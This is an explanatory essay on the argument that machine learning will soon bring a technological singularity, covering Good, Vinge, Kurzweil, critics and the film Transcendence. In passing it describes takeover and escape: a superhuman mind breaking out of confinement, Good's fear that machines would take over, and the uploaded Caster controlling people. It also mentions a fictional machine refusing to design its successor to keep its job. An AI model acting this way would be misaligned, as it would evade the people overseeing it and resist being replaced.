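# The argument that machine learning will soon bring a technological singularity

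## What is a technological singularity?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence beyond the human level changes the world so fast that people can no longer predict or steer it. Writers have expected one since the 1960s, and the argument that now gets the most attention starts from machine learning, the method behind present-day AI. The argument has four steps: machine learning will keep improving fast; AI will take over the research that improves AI; better AI and faster research will keep reinforcing each other; and the gains will spread beyond AI research and transform the world. People who accept all four steps usually also expect the singularity soon. Sceptics have disputed each step, as well as the prediction that it will happen soon.

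Some of this dispute is about the future and some of it is about words, because "singularity" has at least three meanings.

### Three ideas with one name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, separated different ideas of a technological singularity in a short piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each idea a modest core claim and a strong claim.

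*Accelerating change* is the idea that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who expect roughly as much change in the next fifty years as in the last fifty will underestimate it. The strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions, including AI, will arrive. Its best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

The *event horizon* is the idea that the future becomes different in kind once technology produces minds smarter than human ones, since human brains have done all the inventing so far. In the strong version, held by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, nobody can predict anything beyond that point. The supporting analogy is that a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. But the analogy doesn't show that nothing can be predicted, because an ordinary club player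 who couldn't predict Deep Blue's moves could still have predicted losing to it.

An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which machines that are better than people at designing machines quickly design a series of still better ones. The term comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Yudkowsky, who agreed with Good, compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction. In this version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process produces minds far beyond the human level before it reaches a physical limit.

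The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to the event horizon thesis, nobody can predict that period, and according to the intelligence explosion thesis, progress will not keep the steady pace that the forecast assumes. So a smooth upward trend in AI abilities is good evidence for accelerating change but does not by itself show that an intelligence explosion is coming.

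*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), written after several years of collecting essays for and against the idea, concludes that careful accounts of the singularity share three elements: acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. The discontinuity is a break in history past which people cannot see, as an outside observer cannot see past the event horizon of a black hole. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because he thinks smarter machines would be one more step in a very long series of increasingly complex systems. Eden also distinguishes a singularity of machines, the only kind that the argument from machine learning concerns, from one in which people amplify their own minds with technology.

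### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on game theory and early computing. *John von Neumann* (1958), by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that these made it look as if "some essential singularity in the history of the race" lay ahead, after which people could not go on living as they had.

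Later authors have read a good deal into Ulam's sentence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), for example, says that von Neumann applied the word "singularity" to the intelligence explosion. But the sentence does not mention intelligent machines, Good did not publish his argument until 1965, and Ulam was paraphrasing his friend from memory. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology*, traced the crisis to a globe that had become too small and too badly organised for its technology, now that industry could no longer keep expanding into new territory.

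Eden derives the term from black holes rather than mathematics. That fits the idea of an event horizon reasonably well, but it fits Ulam's phrase "essential singularity" poorly. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every complex value, so no trend can be extrapolated past it. Ulam and von Neumann would both have known this technical meaning, but Ulam does not record whether von Neumann intended it.

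### Machine learning in plain words

*Machine learning* means building AI by automatically adjusting a program to fit data or earn rewards, instead of writing its rules by hand. This adjustment is called *training*, and it produces a *model*. A language model contains a very large set of numbers, which produce gibberish early in training. The training software repeatedly gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers to make the prediction slightly better. Later, the model attempts tasks, such as writing code that must pass a test, and the software adjusts the numbers to make whatever led to success more likely.

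*Compute* is the amount of computing available for training AI, running it or doing experiments. The three uses compete for the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only 10 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

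Laboratories can get better models by buying more compute or by finding better methods. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures progress in methods, and is higher the less compute it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. Algorithmic efficiency matters a great deal to the singularity argument because a better training method is an idea plus some code, which an AI could in principle supply without the factories and power stations that more chips would need.

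*Superintelligence* is AI that is better than the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. A program that can only play chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. Some definitions require more than others, as Cunningham (2026) shows by comparing their wording in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The philosopher David Chalmers requires a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The scenario *AI 2027* requires one much better than the best human at every cognitive task, which may be a much lower standard than Chalmers's.

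### Fast, exponential and explosive growth

"Fast" describes how quickly something is growing at the moment. The economist William Nordhaus, in one of the definitions that Cunningham collects, speaks of a singularity once economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. At that rate output doubles in less than four years, far quicker than any large economy manages today. Yet if the rate then stayed at 20 per cent for ever, growth would be merely *exponential*: the same percentage every year and the same time for every doubling. Growth is *explosive*, in the sense that matters for an intelligence explosion, when the percentage itself keeps rising as the thing grows. (Some economists use "explosive" for any growth above 30 per cent a year, which is a statement about speed only.)

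A small equation brings out the difference. Let y be the level of some technology, for instance algorithmic efficiency, and let t be time. The pace of improvement, dy/dt, depends on the level already reached:

dy/dt = y^(1−b)

The number b measures how much harder progress gets as the technology advances. If b is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in y quickens the pace by only about 0.5 per cent, because the easy discoveries have gone. If b is −0.5, the same rise quickens the pace by about 1.5 per cent, because the help each advance gives to the next outweighs the added difficulty. Economists call this percentage response an elasticity. In every case in the table, y starts at 1.

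| b | Kind of growth | y at t = 1 | y at t = 1.9 | Time taken by the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | slowing relative to size | 2.25 | 3.8 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 |
| 0 | exponential | 2.7 | 6.7 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 |
| −0.5 | explosive | 4 | 400 | 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 |

All three cases start at the same speed, so an observer can't tell from the initial speed which kind of growth is under way. Even at t = 1, the exponential case has reached 2.7 and the explosive case 4, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. By t = 1.9, they have reached 6.7 and 400. In the slowing case, y still grows at an increasing absolute pace and eventually passes any level, but its percentage growth rate falls.

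In the explosive case, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore take a total time of only 2, and the equation gives infinity at t = 2. This is a mathematical singularity, and it means only that the equation no longer applies. Everitt and colleagues treat a technological singularity in a similar way, loosely, as a point where our models break down.

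In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve to 24 estimates of past world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose a Friday the 13th partly as a joke, but the curve was serious. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) contrasts it with the growth of bacteria in a warm dish, which double every few hours at a constant rate. People can think, so a larger population can also find better ways to support itself, and growth speeds up. In the equation above, b is about −1 for the fitted curve. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling times the curve implied as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Actual population followed the formula until the 1990s, then fell below it. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) attributes this to the human life-span,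 which limits how short the timescale of growth can become.

This history both supports and weakens the singularity argument. It suggests that feedback from more minds to faster growth operated for most of two thousand years. But that feedback ended decades before the date in the equation, when a factor the equation left out began to matter.

Growth can keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity at any date, if the percentage growth rate rises slowly enough. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones call this a Type I explosion, and they call growth that reaches infinity by some date a Type II explosion. The choice of measure also matters because, as Everitt and colleagues note, growth that looks exponential on one measure of intelligence may look linear on another. Algorithmic efficiency has a natural unit, the amount of compute saved, but intelligence has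 no unit that everyone accepts, so a claim that AI is improving "exponentially" needs a stated unit.

### Recursive self-improvement

AI that improves AI is usually called *recursive self-improvement*. An older, strict definition in the Alignment Forum's entry *Recursive Self-Improvement* requires a system to improve its own ability to make improvements, as a program might by rewriting itself. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes this "hard" version from an "easy" one, in which AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs.

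The industry doesn't agree on what the term means either. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* applied it to AI that helps speed up AI research. A month later, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reserved it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote that AI could not yet do this. Clark has since distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one in which AI laboratories become steadily more productive. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that some people, including Elon Musk, use the term for any feedback, while others use it only when the feedback makes growth faster than exponential.

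Recursive self-improvement has been happening for a long time under the loosest of these definitions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which power better tools for designing chips. Under Anthropic's definition it has not started, so two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it is happening.

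The definitions also leave out how the rate of improvement changes over time, which is what the argument most depends on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a feedback loop alone does not determine this. In every row of the table above, y feeds back into its own rate of improvement, but y explodes in only one. Full automation does not determine it either. Progress at a laboratory with no human staff would still slow if the difficulty of making discoveries grew faster than its AI researchers' ability to make them, while progress at a laboratory that still employed people might speed up.

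For this reason Cunningham and colleagues set the term aside and ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. According to estimates they cite, staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and the stock of AI chips has been growing more than threefold a year. This growth alone could speed up progress for a while, so the definition holds both inputs fixed to isolate what AI adds to its own improvement. Laboratories could then measure whether that feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

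Self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker condition than a singularity. It is also weaker than an "intelligence explosion", which Cunningham and colleagues use to mean that capabilities reach infinity in finite time. The acceleration could be limited to AI research if models became extremely good at making algorithms more efficient but improved much less at other work. It could also be brief, because some efficiency gains have a ceiling. Software that already uses a chip at half of its maximum efficiency can at most become twice as efficient, however capable the AI that works on it.

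## What did Good, Vinge and Kurzweil argue?

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design one better than itself. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left people far behind. He concluded that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This argument takes up three sentences of a long paper that is mostly about how a brain or a machine might store meaning.

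### The gap in Good's argument

Part of this follows easily. By definition, the machine surpasses human intelligence before it designs anything. If people managed to design it, and it is better than people at designing machines, it can probably design one better than itself. But an explosion also requires each improvement to be large enough, and to come soon enough, for the process to speed up. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, the second 110, the third 115 and the fourth 117.5, with each gain half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. Good gave no reason to rule out such a series. Chalmers later added the missing assumption to the argument as a separate premise.

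Good also said little about the step from a machine as clever as a person to an ultraintelligent one. B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could get ultraintelligence for twice the money, but he did not explain why. Twice the hardware might give the same mind at double the speed, or two such minds, and neither would obviously surpass every human at everything.

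Good responded to a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it fears losing its job. He wrote that such a machine could instead gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn, probably using a vast artificial neural network, a web of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. He thought instructors would train it with positive and negative reinforcement, much as adults teach a child, and that it would need to handle ordinary language with ease. His description roughly matches how laboratories build language models sixty years later.

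Good's interest in learning machines went back to a 1958 lecture at IBM. In that lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he discussed the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's design for a machine that would learn to tell shapes apart without anyone programming the difference. Good defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to improve. He added that the method for making those changes is also a procedure, so experience can improve it too, along with the method for improving that method. This comes close to recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

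According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good told an interviewer in 1996 that neural networks had moved him to write his 1965 paper. But his three-sentence argument would be equally strong if people had written the first machine's program by hand. People might get the first machine through learning, but the explosion comes from machines designing machines, on principles that Good declined to guess.

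Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century. No one did. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

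### Vinge's singularity

Vinge linked the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence in the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni. He calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Much of this short opinion column was about the trouble the idea caused for novelists. He compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole and complained that nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

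The full case came ten years later, in a talk at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, began with four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers might become superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind;
- the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman;
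- biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge thought that having four possible routes was a reason to be confident that one would succeed. But he observed that every route except the biological one depends on better computer hardware, so three of the four would fail if hardware didn't improve enough.

Vinge also based his date on hardware. Computer power had followed a remarkably steady curve for decades, and from this trend he concluded that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The calculation needed an estimate of how much computing a brain does, and the experts he reported disagreed widely. At a 1992 workshop, most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor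 of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak.

Even an exact figure would have given a date only for the hardware. Vinge expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts", which would delay intelligent machines until computers were well beyond the power of the brain. He gave no trend for software and no estimate of the delay. His later talks still started from the hardware trend. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) asked his audience to assume a few more decades of exponential improvement in computing. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) based three of four scenarios on the future of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

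Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue what would happen after the first superhuman mind. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works, and natural selection tests each design by letting creatures live or die. Humans can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would, he argued, bring a change as great as the one from animals to people. He saw "no reason" why those machines would not create still more intelligent ones on a still shorter time scale. This is Good's inference with an analogy added. The analogy makes one large jump in speed believable, but it does not show that a second would follow, let alone that it would come sooner.

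Vinge then argued that people cannot predict what will happen after the singularity. He called it a point where they must discard their old models, and he described science fiction writers as the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future". His essay still makes many predictions about that period. Vinge thought human extinction possible, expected superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, and imagined them copying and merging parts of themselves.

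Vinge thought governments could not prevent the singularity, even if all of them understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it only ensures somebody else gets it first. Rules strict enough to control a superhuman mind would also make it less able, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. He expected confinement to fail too, because a person who thought a million times faster than his jailers would find a way out within a few years of his own time, which would be minutes for them.

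The argument from competition explains well why a single country would be reluctant to stop alone. Whether many countries could stop together depends on how easily they can check on one another and how much visible equipment the work needs, and Vinge considered neither. His reasons therefore don't fully support his claim that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He did think people could have some influence over how the singularity begins.

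The longest practical part of the essay is about amplifying human intelligence, which Vinge thought would be much easier than building AI. He argued that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people, and that adding to a working mind ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then building one. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, software that lets a group of colleagues think as one, and direct connections to the nerves. He had hoped that this approach would also be clearly safer, but he ended up unsure. Amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" with competitive instincts that evolved over millions of years, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

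Machine learning has almost no place in these arguments. Vinge mentioned neural networks in passing, as a field that would benefit from closer contact with biology. No step in his argument relies on a program that improves by training, so a reader in 1993 could have accepted the whole essay and still believed that programmers would write the first superhuman mind line by line.

### Would superhuman minds be unpredictable?

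The economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen responded, though Good did not, and an open debate followed on a mailing list. In his replies, Vinge noted that people had usually doubted whether machines could equal human minds at all. These critics instead mostly attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

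Vinge had said that people would understand superhuman minds no better than a goldfish understands people. Hanson objected that goldfish fail because they have no abstract thought. He argued that people, who can reason in general terms, ought to understand a cleverer mind in outline, even if it takes them a long time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people will build the first superhuman minds and so may be able to decide what those minds want, which is a good guide to what a very capable agent will bring about. He also argued that if nobody could foresee any consequence of the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well.

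The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned the word "singularity". He argued that prediction only means judging some futures more likely than others, and that the laws of physics and computation already let us do that. For example, a superhuman machine will very probably never send a signal faster than light, and computer scientists have proved that no computer can solve certain problems efficiently.

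Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition, and that a more level-headed picture had come to seem plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. In this picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person. It would sit on top of an immense unconscious apparatus, and the whole would resemble a human being with extraordinarily good intuition. He was, however, ready to defend the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also regretted that the word "singularity" made people think something would become infinite, which he had never meant.

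This is a much weaker claim than that an opaque wall hides the future. If progress only becomes harder to understand, people lose foresight by degrees, and they might still foresee some very important things, such as whether they keep control. Vinge agreed that it was worth trying to foresee such things. He wrote that if the transition was slow, thinking about what superhuman minds would be like was "a matter of life and death".

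Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that nearly everyone would agree that a billion more years of technology could produce superhuman machines and a world that is hard to picture. He accepted this claim but disputed Vinge's timing. Vinge expected the machines within decades and the unrecognisable world within a few years of them, and had supported this only with the comparison with evolution. Hanson read the comparison as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he found two facts against it. Growth had accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Over the next century, computers became vastly faster and growth hardly changed.

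The first fact shows that growth can speed up for other reasons, which Vinge need not deny. The second is more damaging, but twentieth-century computers did calculations for human researchers, who still had the ideas and chose the experiments. Faster calculation would then do little to speed up research as a whole. Vinge's case concerned machines that also do the thinking, and in 1998 nobody had any data about those. Hanson's complaint that Vinge had not analysed the speed of the transition still stood. Vinge thought a fast transition was more likely, but hoped for a slow one because it would be "ever so much safer".

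### How Vinge thought it might fail

Vinge took the possibility of failure more seriously than many of his followers did. His 1993 essay describes a scenario in which engineers cannot automate the design of ever more complicated chips, hardware progress levels off soon after 2000, and no superhuman intelligence emerges. In the 1998 replies he invented a rule for such a world, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that the best a software system can do rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each tenfold increase in hardware therefore adds the same fixed amount, and a millionfold increase adds only six such steps. Vinge wanted to know what people would observe if the rule were true, but he did not assert that it was.

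In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, his notes for a talk to the Long Now Foundation, Vinge (2007) described how software failures could prevent the singularity. Projects that try to exploit more powerful computers fail more and more spectacularly. Customers stop paying for hardware that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends for lack of demand, although physics would have allowed it to continue. Research on new materials then stagnates. Vinge called the result the Age of Failed Dreams, and imagined old enthusiasts in care homes in 2040 asking what had happened to the singularity.

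Most of the talk was about what humanity should do with a long future of that kind. His scenarios included a return to the Cold War's nuclear stand-off, a peaceful golden age, and a cycle of disasters and recoveries, which he feared was much more plausible than the golden age. He recommended research into longer lives and self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. But he thought the singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

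Vinge's warning signs have held up better than his dates. The first sign on his 2007 list that the singularity is not coming is that writing software remains a job for software engineers. In 1998 he had described a sign that it is coming. If people began to get results from very powerful hardware by "non-deterministic, biological approaches", he wrote, they were probably heading for the singularity, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in the terms we use for animals. Machine learning fits that description quite closely, since researchers have to study a trained model's behaviour to find out what it can do. Vinge's main argument ignored this approach, but his warning signs included it as a way round the software problem.

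### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil relied on trends even more than Vinge did, and he traced them through the whole of history. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that evolution, first of living things and then of technology, uses the products of each stage to make the next, so the stages get shorter. Any single technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then fast, until it reaches its limits. Kurzweil held that by then people have found a replacement, and that the series of S-curves adds up to one long exponential curve.

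Computing was Kurzweil's best example. He worked out how many calculations per second a thousand dollars would buy on each of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century, and plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line. The points curved upwards, so the growth was faster than exponential. He estimated that computing power for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The machines used electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and Moore's law described only the last of these five technologies.

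Kurzweil explained the upward bend with a small model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the power of a computer and N the amount that people spend on computing. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing in use:

V = aW and dW/dt = cNV, so dW/dt = acNW

The percentage growth rate of W is then acN. If spending is constant, this rate is constant too, and W grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the rate does too, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth. This is a Type I explosion, because W remains finite at every date. Better computers help to make better computers in both versions, but Kurzweil assumed that this feedback was exactly strong enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant, so the extra acceleration comes entirely from growth in spending.

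The essay's most famous figure, that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, rests on Kurzweil's simpler assumption that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. Counting each of the ten decades at its final rate gives 20, 40, 80 and so on up to 10,240 years of progress, a total of 20,460. The arithmetic is correct, but "progress" has no unit, and the doubling time was his own estimate.

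Kurzweil's route to the singularity also differs from Vinge's. Vinge expected a sharp change after the arrival of a superhuman mind. Kurzweil expected people to scan the brain, copy its methods into software and gradually join their own minds to the machines, so there need be no moment when something alien takes over. The publisher's note in his *The Singularity is Nearer* recalls this vision of merging and his forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he put the singularity itself in 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence produced in a single year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he was writing. That date marks a threshold he chose on a smooth curve, and his whole method required prediction to succeed, though Vinge held that it must fail.

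### Modis and the choice of milestones

Kurzweil had no prices to plot for the long run of history, so he used milestones, from the origin of life through language and writing to the computer. He plotted how long ago each one happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The points lay close to a straight line, with the gaps between milestones getting shorter towards the present. To answer the suspicion that he had picked events to suit his theory, he used fifteen lists by other people.

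Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, had gathered much of that material himself, and he objected to how Kurzweil interpreted it. The points on the chart are events that each list's compiler judged important, not measurements. Using many lists removes the quirks of one compiler but not a bias they all share, and people remember the recent past in more detail. If a historian picks out events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which fall on Kurzweil's straight line whatever else happened in between. A historian in 1800 with the same habits would have drawn the same line and found the singularity just ahead. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, made this last point in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006).

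Modis also showed that the data, even if accepted, fit a future in which change slows. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he reduced thirteen lists to 28 milestones and fitted an exponential and an S-curve to them. He preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change had already peaked and would decline from then on. An S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it nears its midpoint, so the earlier milestones are little help in choosing between the two. The choice depends on the last few milestones, where the selection of events is most open to dispute.

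The history of computing gives real support to Kurzweil's answer that a new S-curve always takes over from the old one. This happened four times in a century, and his figures for price and performance do not depend on which milestones someone chooses. The figures are evidence that hardware kept getting cheaper through several changes of technology, but they do not measure what software can do with that hardware. Vinge left the same gap between a computer as powerful as a brain and a machine that thinks.

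## Did the 2014 film Transcendence make the idea popular?

*Transcendence* probably did not make the idea popular on its own. The Hollywood thriller, starring Johnny Depp, opened in April 2014, and four prominent scientists used its release to warn the public about superhuman AI. But the film did badly, newspapers had been writing more about AI since 2009, and several other events of 2014 and 2015 could explain the attention that followed.

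### A singularity without machine learning

In an early speech, the film's hero, an AI researcher named Will Caster, looks forward to a machine more intelligent than people. He mentions the word "singularity" but prefers to call the event "transcendence". The critic Gary Westfahl, in *The Colossus of Northern California*, guessed that the new name was meant to explain the title to viewers who could not otherwise work it out.

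Anti-technology terrorists shoot Caster with a radioactive bullet. In the few weeks he has left, his wife Evelyn, also a scientist, copies his mind into a computer by scanning him, attaching electrodes to his head and having him recite the dictionary. The uploaded Caster asks for an internet connection, gets one, and becomes far more intelligent than any person. Over two years in a desert town, he develops microscopic machines that heal the sick and clean up the environment, but also let him control the people they heal. Evelyn and his former colleagues turn against him. He eventually accepts a computer virus that destroys him, along with the internet and the world's electricity supply.

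This story shows the last of the argument's four steps, in which superhuman intelligence transforms the world, and something like the third, since Caster uses his abilities to become more capable. It leaves out the first two. Nobody trains a program until it can do AI research, because Caster's mind is uploaded from his brain. The film does include a machine called the Physically Independent Neural Network, but it is the uploaded mind that becomes superhuman. A viewer who found the story convincing would not have learned whether or when machine learning could bring a singularity.

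The film is closer to Kurzweil's vision of people merging with machines. According to Vice's *The Pop Singularity of 'Transcendence'*, it may have been the first science fiction film to present his version of the singularity, with its nanotechnology and refusal to accept death. Westfahl saw in it the older plot of *The Colossus of New York* (1958), in which colleagues put a dying scientist's brain into a giant robot, and he grows cold and dangerous but shows some human warmth just before the end. Westfahl also thought the screenwriter had faced Vinge's problem of imagining a mind greater than one's own. The superhuman Caster spends his time on health care and pollution because audiences want stories about people.

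*Transcendence* cost at least $100 million to make and took about $103 million worldwide. Since cinemas keep a large part of their takings, it lost money. Only $23 million came from North America, or fewer than three million tickets at roughly $8 each. Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews, counted 19 per cent of 228 reviews as favourable. In one of the kinder reviews, published in the British Film Institute's magazine Sight & Sound (BFI, 2014), Michael Atkinson complained of plot holes and found the film "far too timid" for its "large, troublesome ideas", though he was glad that a mainstream film had raised them. He predicted that everyone would forget it within a few years. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Transcendence* gives another reason for the poor takings: audiences used to clear heroes and villains could not tell which Caster was.

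### The scientists' warning

The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell timed their article *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) for the film's first weekend. It appeared in the Huffington Post, and The Independent then published a nearly identical version, *Stephen Hawking*, on 1 May. Both versions open with the film and warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, though tempting, might be the worst mistake in history.

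They listed self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana as signs of rapid progress. They attributed these to unprecedented investment and maturing theory, and expected far more in the coming decades. They then argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain. From there, they followed Good's argument to an intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity.

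The article claims only that such an explosion is possible, and that it might not look like the one in the film. Its examples give little indication of when one might happen. Self-driving cars and phone assistants show that AI was becoming useful, but neither helped anyone do AI research, so they are evidence about the first step of the argument but not the second. The article never mentions machine learning or the result that had most impressed researchers, the 2012 victory of a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to recognise objects in photographs.

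The authors' practical advice needed less evidence. They imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message that it would arrive in a few decades. People would surely prepare, they wrote, yet hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the risks of AI. The comparison takes the arrival date for granted, which sceptics dispute. But someone who thought there was only a one in ten chance of the aliens arriving would probably still want to prepare.

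At least three of the four authors already had ties to institutes they named. Tegmark was a founder of the Future of Life Institute, and *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists Tegmark, Russell and Hawking as the centre's advisers. The film gave them an occasion to write about the dangers these institutes studied.

### Scientists at the cinema

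On 9 May, Russell and the neuroscientist Christof Koch discussed the film on American radio, in Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014). Neither found the upload believable. According to a written account of the interview, The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about 'conscious' machines* (2014), Koch said nobody knew how detailed a copy of a brain would have to be. He said a person has about a quadrillion contacts between nerve cells, where memories are stored, and scientists could not yet accurately simulate a worm with 302 nerve cells. Russell pointed out that the film's researchers use only about 25 electrodes.

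These objections apply to Caster but not to a singularity that starts from machine learning, which doesn't require copying a brain. It doesn't require consciousness either, though the film's characters keep asking about it. Russell said that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would give it back, because nobody has any idea how. Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing machines, whether or not it feels anything.

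Russell accepted a very strong form of that argument. Once a machine can improve its own software and hardware, he said, "there's no limit to how smart it can become". This has the same gap as Good's version, since each improvement might be smaller than the last, but Russell was more concerned with control. In *Christof Koch and Stuart Russell on machine superintelligence*, a set of excerpts published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he compared a superintelligent machine to a genie that grants wishes too literally. If people asked it to end human suffering, it might end human life. He doubted that anyone could word the request safely, since lawmakers have failed for 300 years to write tax laws without loopholes. Koch agreed about the danger but placed it within the next fifty to a hundred years, a much longer timescale than the "soon" of today's argument.

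Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, argued in *Film Review* (2014) that people tend to underestimate a danger that has never occurred, because they struggle to imagine it, and often overestimate it once they can. A film could therefore make people more worried about AI without giving them new evidence. Baum wanted films to convey the risks accurately, and he noted that Caster's rise is fairly slow and that many commentators expected real AI to be more powerful than Caster. Even so, the other characters can stop Caster only because he lets them.

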